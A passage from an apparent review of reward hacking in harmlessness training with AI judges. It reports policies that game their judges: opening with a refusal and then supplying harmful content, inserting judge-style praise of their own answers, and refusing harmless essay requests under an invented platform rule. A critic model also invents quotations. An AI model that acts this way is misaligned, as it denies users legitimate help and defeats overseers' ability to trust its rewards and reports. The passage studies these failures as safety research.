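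| Jev's probability, with gpt-4o-mini where Jev was unsure | 1.58 → 2.59; 1.65 → 2.27 | 1.03 → 1.11; 0.92 → 1.19 | 2.3%; 9.7% |
| gpt-4o-mini's yes or no | 1.67 → 2.71; 2.17 → 2.60 | 1.03 → 1.17; 1.41 → 1.29 | 6.0%; 7.7% |
| WildGuard's probability | 0.27 → 0.21; 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01; 1.18 → 1.54 | 4.0%; 6.3% |

When Lee and colleagues turned Jev's probability into a yes or no, passed harm rose significantly with both seeds. These were the only significant increases Qwen3Guard detected across all harmful prompts, and they meet the criterion for escape. The success rate of HarmBench attacks still fell, so a developer looking only at that benchmark would have thought the reward was working.

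Jev was the judge in both versions, so its errors alone can't explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be that GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose Jev gives seven refusals a harm probability of 0.01 and one harmful answer 0.06, confidently accepting all eight. If the reward is based on the probability, the harmful answer gets 0.94 and each refusal gets 0.99. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the tiny standard deviation, which gives the harmful answer an advantage of −2.65, so training still makes it less likely. With a yes-or-no reward, all eight replies get 1 and provide no training signal. A graded reward can therefore reduce harm that the judge's verdict misses, provided the judge scores that harm slightly worse than a refusal.

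In the Llama runs, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts were uninformative under the yes-or-no reward because all eight rewards were identical. The figure was 70% to 75% when the reward was the probability.

This could explain why passed harm didn't fall, but not why it rose. Some rise is expected when training removes the replies the judge catches, because their probability moves to replies it accepts, including harmful ones. But judging by the early rates of harm, that shift would have raised passed harm by only about a fifth, and it rose by 63% and 87%. The reward for not refusing borderline prompts may also have made the policy more willing to answer harmful ones. Lee and colleagues did not test either explanation.

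The results for gpt-4o-mini suggest that the yes-or-no form matters with other judges too, but they are less clear. According to Qwen3Guard, passed harm rose in all four Llama runs that used gpt-4o-mini's verdicts for some or all replies and fell in the four corresponding Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant. No Qwen run used Jev's yes or no, so the evidence for escape under that reward comes from a single model.

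Passed harm rose most on medical and mental-health prompts. Under Jev's yes-or-no reward, it rose on these by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on the others. Health prompts are only a tenth of the harmful prompts, so they account for just over a third of the total rise. Hedged advice could produce this pattern, since health answers often include warnings, but Lee and colleagues do not describe how these replies were worded. They also split the prompts by subject only after seeing the results, and the change on the health prompts was not significant when gpt-oss-120b judged the replies.

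The benchmark scores also change a lot during training. In one run with gpt-4o-mini's verdicts, 73% of HarmBench attacks succeeded at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300. With only two seeds per reward, small differences between the final scores mean little.

### Refusals followed by the harmful content

Hedged compliance was clearest when WildGuard supplied the reward. Feng and colleagues found that adding a refusal sentence to a harmful reply can make WildGuard accept it. A policy trained against WildGuard can therefore get a high reward by opening with a refusal, almost regardless of what follows.

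As judged by gpt-oss-120b, passed harm rose significantly in one of the two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01%. In the other it rose from 1.18% to 1.54%, which was not significant. Most of the replies behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had requested. This time the policy produced the refusal-then-compliance pattern during training, instead of researchers adding the refusal by hand.

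Late in the first run, WildGuard confidently passed 310 replies that gpt-oss-120b judged harmful. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of them unsafe, though it may have labelled some of the others controversial, which Lee and colleagues count as safe. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the rate of harmful replies that passed stayed at about 0.2% in both runs.

Either Qwen3Guard shares some of WildGuard's weakness or gpt-oss-120b was too strict. A shared weakness is plausible because Feng and colleagues found that refusal sentences also changed some of Qwen3Guard's verdicts on harm. Llama's average score on the StrongREJECT benchmark also supports gpt-oss-120b's verdicts. It rose from 0.018 before training to 0.046 and 0.031 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1. But these scores are still very low, and the share of successful HarmBench attacks fell to 4.0% and 6.3%. Nobody has established why the two benchmarks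 moved in opposite directions, and no human has checked the replies.

Even by gpt-oss-120b's count, the policy became less harmful overall. In the first run, passed harm rose from 9.7% of the harm that gpt-oss-120b found early on to 66% of what it found later. Together with the amounts of passed harm, these shares imply that total harm fell from about 9.8% of replies to 3.0%. In the second run, it fell from about 13.6% to 2.6%. Training removed most of the harm that WildGuard could detect, and WildGuard confidently accepted most of what was left.

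In both runs with Jev's probability, passed harm fell, as judged by gpt-oss-120b. These runs started from the same Llama model and used the same prompt pool, settings and form of reward, so switching the judge to WildGuard seems to have caused the rise. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of WildGuard's weakness on refusal sentences, because WildGuard differs from Jev in other ways and also supplied the reward for not refusing borderline and ordinary prompts.

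It is also unclear why the policy went on to supply the content, since a plain refusal would have earned about as much reward. Borderline prompts may be the reason, because the reward penalised refusals on those prompts, and WildGuard's labelling rules do not count a reply that declines and then helps as a refusal. If the policy could not reliably tell borderline prompts from harmful ones, declining first and then answering might have scored well on both. Researchers could test this guess by checking whether replies to borderline prompts show the same pattern.

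WildGuard's weakness also matters when developers use it to evaluate a trained model. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes safety training for a four-billion-parameter policy. The developers did not evaluate the result with Qwen3Guard because of the risk of "metric hack". They measured safety with a much larger Qwen model and WildGuard, and measured refusals with WildGuard. If the policy had learned to put refusals in front of harmful answers, WildGuard would probably have accepted many of these responses, and the developers would have had to rely on the larger model to detect them.

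The Qwen3Guard developers also filtered their training prompts, which may have made hedging less likely. Before training, they sampled eight replies to each prompt and dropped the prompts whose replies were all safe or all unsafe. This removed the prompts that the policy almost never answered safely, where a hedged answer would have had no refusal to compete with.

### What people thought of the replies that Jev missed

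Lee and colleagues collected human labels only for models trained against Jev. Two annotators read 200 replies from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs, both trained with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. Sixty of these were replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. In the final human labels, eight of the 60 were harmful (13.3%, 95% confidence interval 5.0% to 23.3%), including two of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe.

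If these labels are right, Qwen3Guard overstated passed harm in these runs by a factor of seven to nine. The labels don't show whether passed harm rose or fell during training, because all 200 replies come from the end of it. They also can't be used to correct the WildGuard figures, which rest on a different reference judge and different kinds of replies. People might find a refusal followed by the requested content easier to classify than the replies in this sample, or they might judge most such replies not harmful as well.

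The labels are uncertain because agreement between the two annotators was low (0.21 after correction for chance). Twenty of the 60 replies were labelled harmful by at least one annotator, but the two never agreed that a reply Jev had confidently passed was harmful. When they disagreed, the final label followed one annotator chosen for that purpose, so each confirmed miss rests on one person's judgement.

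There were ten confirmed misses, the eight above and two more among the replies that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had labelled safe. Lee and colleagues tested whether other judges would catch them. GPT-4o-mini caught none. The frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only the one that gpt-oss-120b had caught, and Qwen3Guard labelled two unsafe.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger judge, did better than gpt-4o-mini on the 40 replies Jev had been unsure about. People labelled nine of those replies harmful, of which gpt-4o-mini caught seven and GPT-5.6 Sol eight. The judges differed more in false alarms, with gpt-4o-mini flagging 58% of the harmless replies in this group and GPT-5.6 Sol 26%. These false alarms may explain why Llama refused more safe prompts when gpt-4o-mini decided the uncertain cases in training. Llama then refused 50% and 39% of OR-Bench's hardest safe prompts, compared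 with 26% and 16% when Jev scored every reply.

The results for the ten misses could mean that judges of all sizes share a blind spot, or that the judges were right about some of these replies, since one of the two annotators never considered them harmful either. The grading prompt for gpt-4o-mini and both frontier models also included the rule that a response that refuses is not harmful. That is true of a plain refusal but could mislead a judge about a reply that refuses first and then helps. Lee and colleagues did not give the frontier models any replies from the WildGuard runs, where such replies were most common.

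## Whether a stronger judge catches it

Stronger judges have had mixed results so far in catching hedged harm. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b flagged many replies that the smaller Qwen3Guard had let through, but two frontier models each caught only one of Jev's ten confirmed misses. A developer can strengthen a judge by using a larger model or one that makes fewer errors on a test before training, giving it better instructions, or letting it reason before each verdict. Most of the evidence on what these changes do during training comes from mathematics and general chat, and very little comes from harmlessness.

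### Larger judges

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether larger models are less easily swayed by an apology. They compared 11 judges from five families, with at least one larger and one smaller model from each. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. One was a request for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. Chat models answered the prompts, and people marked the safer reply in each of 2,303 pairs.

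In the tie test, each judge compared a reply with a copy that opened with an apology and a claim that the chatbot could not respond. The rest of the text was identical, so the correct verdict was a tie, which the judge could choose. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge picked the copy with the apology, minus the percentage in which it picked the original.

The win-rate test is closer to how developers use such judges. The judge compares replies from two different models, and the researchers count how often each model wins. They then add the apology to all of one model's replies and measure the change in that model's win rate, in percentage points. In both tests, they show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results, because many judges favour a reply for its position.

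| Judge | Agreement with people | Preference for the apology (tie test) | Change in win rate from the apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | +48 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 | +4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67 | +10 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | +39 | +1 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 65% | +40 | +5 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 |
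| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | +76 | +12 |

The larger model agreed with people more often in three of the five families, but agreement was a poor predictor of robustness. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, yet it favoured the apology by 66 points, more than Llama 3 8B did. GPT-4 Turbo picked the copy with the apology almost every time. The apology had little effect on Command R Plus, which tied for the lowest agreement.

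A larger judge seems to help more in the win-rate test, where the smaller model was more sensitive in four of the five families. The exception was GPT-4, whose smallest model was slightly less sensitive than the two larger ones. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that small models may pick up a bias towards apologies from the larger models that developers use to train them.

The apology had much less effect in the win-rate test, probably because the two replies usually differed in other ways that decided the verdict. It seems to work mainly as a tie-breaker, but that can matter in training when no reply to a prompt is a refusal, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward.

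These results are limited evidence about harmlessness judges, because a reply can win a comparison for its apology and still be labeled "harmful" when the judge scores it alone. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model that Zhou and colleagues tested on single replies, almost never changed a correct verdict because of a token refusal.

Tests on finished replies can't show what happens once a policy adapts to a judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for reward models of different sizes. A reward model with six billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimised a policy against each one. The policy's true score, meaning its score from the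 six-billion-parameter model, rose at first and later fell. In reinforcement learning it followed the formula

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The value of α was about the same for all the reward models, while β varied smoothly with their size and was lower for larger ones. According to the formula, the true score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). In an invented example with α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5. A larger reward model therefore allows more training before the true score starts to fall, but it does not prevent the fall.

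Liu, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They had gpt-oss-120b score replies to general instructions on a scale of 0 to 9, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores without reasoning first. They then used these judges to train three chat models of four to eight billion parameters. The chat models learned to get high scores from their own judges, most of them the maximum of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. With a larger judge, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the largest judge did not prevent the fall.

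### More accurate judges

Developers can measure a judge's accuracy before training with it, and larger judges tend to be more accurate. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model to judge which of two summaries was better. The largest model's choices matched human preferences 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the middle one and 62.7% for the smallest.

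However, the smallest model's labels were nearly as useful for training. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the starting policy's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the largest model supplied the labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. This may be because many of the extra errors were random, if so they would partly cancel during training. The small models were more biased towards one position, but the researchers removed much of the effect by asking about each pair in both orders. They compared model sizes only on summaries, so the result doesn't show how small a harmlessness judge can safely be.

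In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested more directly whether accuracy before training predicts how far a policy can exploit a judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained to solve grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The judge saw the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and its probability of answering "yes, this is correct" determined the reward. Wang trained 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four runs each.

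Wang measured each judge's initial accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Each judge's cut-off for acceptance was set so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. The depth of hacking is then the increase in the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, divided by the share it rejected at the start:

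depth = (share accepted later − share accepted at the start) / (1 − share accepted at the start)

A depth of 0 means the judge is as reliable on wrong solutions as before, and a depth of 1 means it accepts every wrong solution. The table shows the seven judges used to train the smaller policy, with depth averaged over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted later | Depth of hacking |
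|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |

Policies exploited the larger judge in each family less deeply. Size was a poor guide across families, because judges with seven to eight billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. The rank correlation between AUC and depth across all 12 pairings was −0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.14. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the pairings as independent even though they share judges and policies.

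Accuracy therefore helped, but the most accurate judge in the table still went from accepting 16% of wrong solutions to 47%. None of the pairings improved the policy's average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points at any stage. When Wang replaced the judge with a check against the correct answers, the larger policy gained 5.4 points by the end of training. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with correct rewards, so the judges alone don't explain its flat accuracy.

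The judges trained by Liu and colleagues are a counterexample to choosing a judge by its accuracy. Their 14-billion-parameter judge, which didn't reason before scoring, had an agreement of 87.8 with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A four-billion-parameter judge that did reason had 85.9. Yet gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policy trained with the larger judge eventually fell, while its scores for a policy trained with the smaller one rose.

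This may be because Wang measured accuracy on solutions from the policies about to be trained, whereas Liu and colleagues measured agreement on replies from other models. A test on the policy's own replies is more likely to include the patterns the policy would exploit. For a harmlessness judge, that would mean testing on the policy's own harmful replies, including hedged ones. Even then, the policy may write replies late in training that it almost never wrote at the start.

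### Better instructions

A better grading prompt can remove most of a known weakness. One reduced GPT-4o-mini's flip rate for the token refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%. Prompt changes made less difference when Lee, Phatale and colleagues had PaLM 2 choose the more harmless of two replies. Agreement with people was 69.4% with a short prompt, 70.1% with a more detailed one, and 72.1% with the short prompt plus two worked examples. They did not test cautious wording separately, so agreement on hedged replies could have changed more than overall agreement did.

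Better instructions also did not prevent exploitation of the judges that Liu and colleagues used in training. They had gpt-oss-120b write a list of criteria for each request and gave the list to their 14-billion-parameter judge. The criteria raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning and from 87.8 to 89.7 after fine-tuning, when its agreement was higher than that of any of the reasoning judges. The policy still learned to exploit the judge in much the same way as it did without the criteria.

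The low flip rate under GPT-4o-mini's better prompt is a good reason to use that prompt, but it doesn't show that training against it would be safe. A prompt that works on fixed test replies removes the errors its author knew about, while a policy in training can keep producing different wording until a reply gets past the judge. Nobody has published a training run that compares the two prompts.

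### Time to reason

The judges in the apology tests had to answer without explaining their choice. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that reasoning in writing might make them harder to sway, but did not test this. In Lee, Phatale and colleagues' comparison of harmlessness labels, reasoning raised the score slightly with the short prompt, from 69.4% to 70.6%, and made no difference with the detailed one.

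Weakening a judge can make it easier to exploit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When they switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its written answer to fewer than 50 words, the policy learned to exploit it faster. They applied both restrictions at once, so it's unclear how much the loss of reasoning contributed.

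Even the unrestricted judge became less reliable as training went on. The rewards it gave rose while the policy's accuracy fell, even though each was the average of eight separate verdicts. The policy had learned to influence the verdict without solving the problem, by inserting comments about the quality of its own answer, written as if they came from the judge. About 90% of its replies included such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

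Reasoning judges gave much better results in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, at least according to gpt-oss-120b. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges to imitate that model's written reasoning as well as its scores. During training, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose along with those from their own judge. Policies severely exploited a judge that reasoned for an average of 43 tokens, but a judge that used about 200 tokens produced better policies, and one that used about 980 did better still.

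Judges achieved this result only when they learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning. Judges that learned to reason only through rewards for correct scores agreed slightly less with gpt-oss-120b, and policies exploited them just as they had exploited judges that didn't reason.

The researchers read 100 replies from the best-scoring policy, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently used the same trick to get its scores. In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused on the grounds that platform policy did not allow it to write essays. It then marked the response as finished, added a note that the refusal was correct and clearly explained, and invented a rule against exactly this kind of request.

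Gpt-oss-120b gave these replies high scores, even though its grading prompt already included rules against manipulation. It still failed to detect the pattern after the researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target it. GPT-4.1 was also vulnerable. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, it rated this policy's replies above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed an eight-billion-parameter model above several frontier models. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored much lower there.

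The requests were harmless and the user got nothing, so these replies are not hedged compliance. But the judges' error resembles WildGuard's weakness: in both cases, a bad reply scores better when it includes text presenting it as a proper refusal. The policy learned this trick against a four-billion-parameter judge, and it also worked on much larger models that were not used to compute its reward.

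That weakens a common safeguard, which is to check the training judge against a stronger one. Here both judges' scores rose together, and only reading the replies showed why. Gpt-oss-120b is also the reference judge that detected the rise in passed harm in Lee and colleagues' WildGuard runs. Its failure here shows that people need to check its verdicts, but not that its verdicts in those runs were wrong, because it judged harm there and overall quality here.

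The trick also appeared late in training. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly until about steps 700 to 1,000 and then much faster, which suggests that the policies had found an effective strategy by then. Lee and colleagues stopped their harmlessness runs after 300 steps, so policies that failed to exploit a judge in those runs might succeed with more training.

Reasoning judges are also expensive. For about 120 hours, Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge. A developer who chose a small judge to save money would lose most of that saving by switching to a reasoning judge.

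### Panels and critics

A developer can combine several judges instead of looking for one strong judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels that decided by majority vote. One contained the larger model from each family, and another contained the smaller models. For the third, they chose Command R Plus because it resisted the influence of added wording. They chose Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for their agreement with people and their opposite preferences about the order of replies.

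Panels agreed with people 70% to 71% of the time, about as often as the best single judges did. The panel of small models reached 70%, higher than any of its members. The hand-picked panel was the least sensitive to superficial wording in both the tie test and the win-rate test, though the apology and the order of the replies still affected it. The researchers chose its members after seeing how each judge did on the same data, so the panel might do worse on new replies.

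A majority vote cancels biases only if they point in different directions, so adding a judge with the same weakness makes a panel more expensive without making it much safer. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology in the tie test, including two of the three on the hand-picked panel, and those two could outvote the third. Guard classifiers seem to share errors too. Lee and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of the 30 harmful replies that Jev had confidently missed, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on about three.

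Kenton and colleagues instead helped the judge by adding a critic that argues against the policy's answer before the judge decides. The same model acts as both policy and critic, and the critic gets more reward when the judge rejects the answer. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The policy's best accuracy was about 75%, compared with 73% without the critic and 77% when training used the correct answers. When the judge was weakened, letting the policy reply to the critic made the judge's verdicts more reliable again.

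The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques. Against the weakened judge, it often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem. A critic of harmlessness might point out that a response still gives break-in instructions below its warning, but it might also learn to make safe answers sound dangerous, which would lead to over-refusal. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, so both possibilities are guesses.

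### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

Kenton and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Their policy started out slightly less accurate than the judge, which was about 66% accurate, and soon overtook it. If reward hacking depends mainly on the gap between them, a judge that works well today will become unsafe as developers use it to train more capable policies. If it depends more on the judge's own errors, developers could test a judge thoroughly and expect the result to hold for somewhat better policies too.

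The experiment with the weakened judge doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it made the judge worse and widened the gap at the same time. Wang tried to separate them by comparing two pairings in which the judge with the larger lead over its policy was less accurate. In one, a three-billion-parameter judge trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, about one-sixth its size. In the other, a seven-billion-parameter judge trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, about one-fifth its size. The first judge also had the larger lead in measured skill.

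The policy exploited the first judge to a depth of 0.5 in about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the second, even though the first had the larger lead. In another comparison, the judge with the larger lead was again exploited sooner, in about 19 steps compared with 37. Both results favour the judge's own ability, rather than its lead, as the explanation.

The full set of 12 pairings does not settle whether depth is more closely related to the gap or to the judge's AUC. Wang calculated the gap from the AUC and the policy's starting accuracy, so within each of the only two policies, the gap and the AUC rose and fell together. The relationship with AUC was closer, but the confidence interval for the difference reached zero.

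Only one of Wang's judges, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the policy it trained. That policy had 1.5 billion parameters and exploited Qwen3-0.6B no sooner than it exploited a judge of its own size. But Qwen3-0.6B solved 58.5% of the test problems by itself, close to the policy's 61%, so it was barely weaker at this task. It also came from a different model family. Both judges ended up accepting about 99% of wrong solutions, so the comparison could not show whether the policy exploited one more fully than the other.

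Older work on reward models also gives little support to the gap explanation. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy and fell short of its predicted score by almost the same amount. They tested only two sizes, so a much larger policy could still behave differently. None of these studies tests a judge that is far less capable than the policy, the case that worries Kenton and colleagues most.

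Results from arithmetic only partly apply to harmlessness. In Wang's experiments, the accepted answers were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong plan or an arithmetic error, and a judge has to follow the mathematics to catch them. Noticing that a response contains ten chemtrail tweets below a disclaimer takes much less ability, and a better prompt was enough to remove most of GPT-4o-mini's errors on token refusals.

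The policy's options also differ. In harmlessness training it can plainly refuse, which usually wins, but a small model that can't solve a maths problem has no equivalent option.

The gap may matter more when a reply is vague or technical. Suppose a model answers a dangerous chemistry question with warnings and an incomplete procedure. To score the reply correctly, the judge needs enough chemistry knowledge to tell whether a reader could easily fill in the missing steps. A policy with more of this knowledge than its judge could leave out only details that are easy to find, and the judge might wrongly score the reply as a safe, general answer. Better instructions would not help a judge that lacks this knowledge. No published experiment has tested this, and most of the harmlessness training described so far used policies of about eight billion parameters, which are unlikely to have much more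 knowledge than their judges.

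## Rewards that stop paying for caveats

When a judge gives a single verdict on a whole reply, a warning or an apology can offset harmful content. Developers can prevent this by changing what the judge scores. The simplest change is a grading prompt that tells the judge to score only the content. This removed most of GPT-4o-mini's errors on token refusals. Other methods split the score into parts, combine the parts with a different formula, or train the judge differently.

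### Separate questions about wording and content

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) built a reward from 21 propositions about a reply, for example that it contains a short apology, criticises the user's values or includes disallowed content. A separate language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each relevant proposition is true.

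The propositions that matter depend on the response the developer wants. A request for malware calls for a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who mentions suicide should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings, encourages them to seek help and gives no methods. Safe requests call for compliance. The table shows how six of the propositions count in each case. "Weight only" means the proposition affects the reward but not how the rules classify the reply.

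| Proposition about the reply | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains disallowed content | Lowest class | Lowest class | Lowest class |
| States an inability to comply | Required | Desired | Weight only |
| Adds anything beyond a brief refusal | Must be false | Not used | Not used |
| Includes a disclaimer | Not used | Desired | Not used |
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | Undesired | Required | Weight only |
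| Criticises the user's request or values | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Weight only |

Mu and colleagues wrote these rules for an experiment, not a product, but the rules show how a developer can specify where a disclaimer belongs. A disclaimer counts in a reply's favour only in a soft refusal, and would count as unwanted extra content in a hard refusal.

The rules sort replies into five classes, and a reply with any disallowed content belongs in the lowest. Suppose a user asks for malware, and the model apologises, declines and then supplies the code. The grader might give probabilities of 0.98 for the apology, 0.97 for the refusal and 0.95 for disallowed content. Mu and colleagues estimate how likely the reply is to be ideal by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for that class. The probability of no disallowed content is 0.05, so these three conditions give 0.98 × 0.97 ×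 0.05, or about 0.05. The polite opening can't make up for the code, because one factor near zero makes the product small.

The total reward adds these probabilities to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is the probability of a proposition or a class, and each w is its weight. To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies of known quality to each training prompt. They then minimised a loss that reaches zero only when every better reply scores at least one point higher than every worse one. This takes a few minutes on a laptop.

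In a test with human raters on 353 prompts, most of them safe, 97.3% of the rule-based model's replies contained no disallowed content, and it answered 97.0% of the safe requests. The figures for a model trained on human safety labels were 100% and 84.7%. That model refused, for example, to explain how to steal a base in baseball. The raters were researchers on the team, but an outside classifier, Llama Guard 2, gave similar safety results. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chats, it rated 95% of the rule-based model's replies safe, compared with 99% for the model trained on human labels.

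The main drawback is the need for a capable grader. The largest one, about the size of GPT-4, was right about disclaimers 99% of the time and about statements of inability to comply 98% of the time. A grader trained with about 0.5% of the computing power was right 68% and 29% of the time. It scored 93% on disallowed content, but that may mean little, because two even smaller graders scored 92.5% and 7.4%, roughly what they would get if the first always answered no and the second always answered yes. Policies trained with smaller graders were about as safe, but they refused more safe requests.

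Asking about refusal and harm separately stops a correct verdict on the refusal from cancelling a correct verdict on the harm, but it doesn't help if the refusal leads the grader to misjudge the harm. Feng and colleagues found that this can happen. In most cases where the larger Qwen3Guard's verdict on harm flipped, its separate verdict on refusal stayed the same. Mu and colleagues do not report how often their grader missed disallowed content that followed a refusal or warning.

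### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI's earlier safety training rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the replacement that OpenAI used in GPT-5 in 2025, which scores what the reply contains. One reward model gives the reply a safety score s from 0 to 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score h from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

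r = h · s

OpenAI also rewrote the policy behind the safety score for requests related to wrongdoing. The score used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not specific instructions. If the user states a harmful intention, the model should decline to give even general information.

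One example shows why OpenAI made the change. A user asked for the electrical values needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3 had learned to decide whether to refuse by judging the request. It answered in full when the wording sounded technical and refused when the same request sounded more suspicious. Given the technical version, GPT-5 withheld the values, pointed to professional standards, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

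Multiplying the scores does not by itself remove the incentive to hedge. The table below multiplies the invented scores from the earlier worked example, in which the judge wrongly gave hedged compliance 0.24 for safety. The last row adds a refusal that also offers safe alternatives.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
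| Open compliance | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hedged compliance | 0.24 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Hedged compliance gets a slightly lower reward than a plain refusal when the developer adds the scores, but twice as high a reward when the developer multiplies them. Multiplying discourages hedging only if the safety score for harmful replies is close to zero, as OpenAI intends for severe violations, or if the policy can find a safe reply that is more useful than a plain refusal. If the judge made a larger error and gave hedged compliance a safety score of, say, 0.6, hedged compliance would get a reward of 0.51, more than even a refusal that offers alternatives.

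OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with two models that differed only in their safety training. The new training made replies safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on the rest. Human reviewers also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and found a third fewer clearly unsafe replies from the new model. They judged the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%.

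The severity of the remaining failures is more informative about hedging. An AI grader rated fewer of the model's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, whereas they should have been as harmful as before if the model had only learned to add warnings. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were rated that harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although the two models also differed in architecture, training data and general ability. The grader rated the warnings and content together, so cautious wording may have lowered some of its ratings. The human reviewers also found fewer clearly unsafe replies, which makes it less likely that wording explains the whole improvement.

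OpenAI's measure of helpfulness gives some credit for caveats. On its four-point scale, a bare refusal gets 1 and a refusal with safety education or an explanation of the risks gets 2. The new model gained more than a point on malicious prompts, and some of that gain may have come from warnings rather than useful alternatives. The method also needs a detailed policy for each kind of harm and two reward models that can apply it. OpenAI suggests that the method works especially well for stronger models.

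### Different rewards for reasoning and answers

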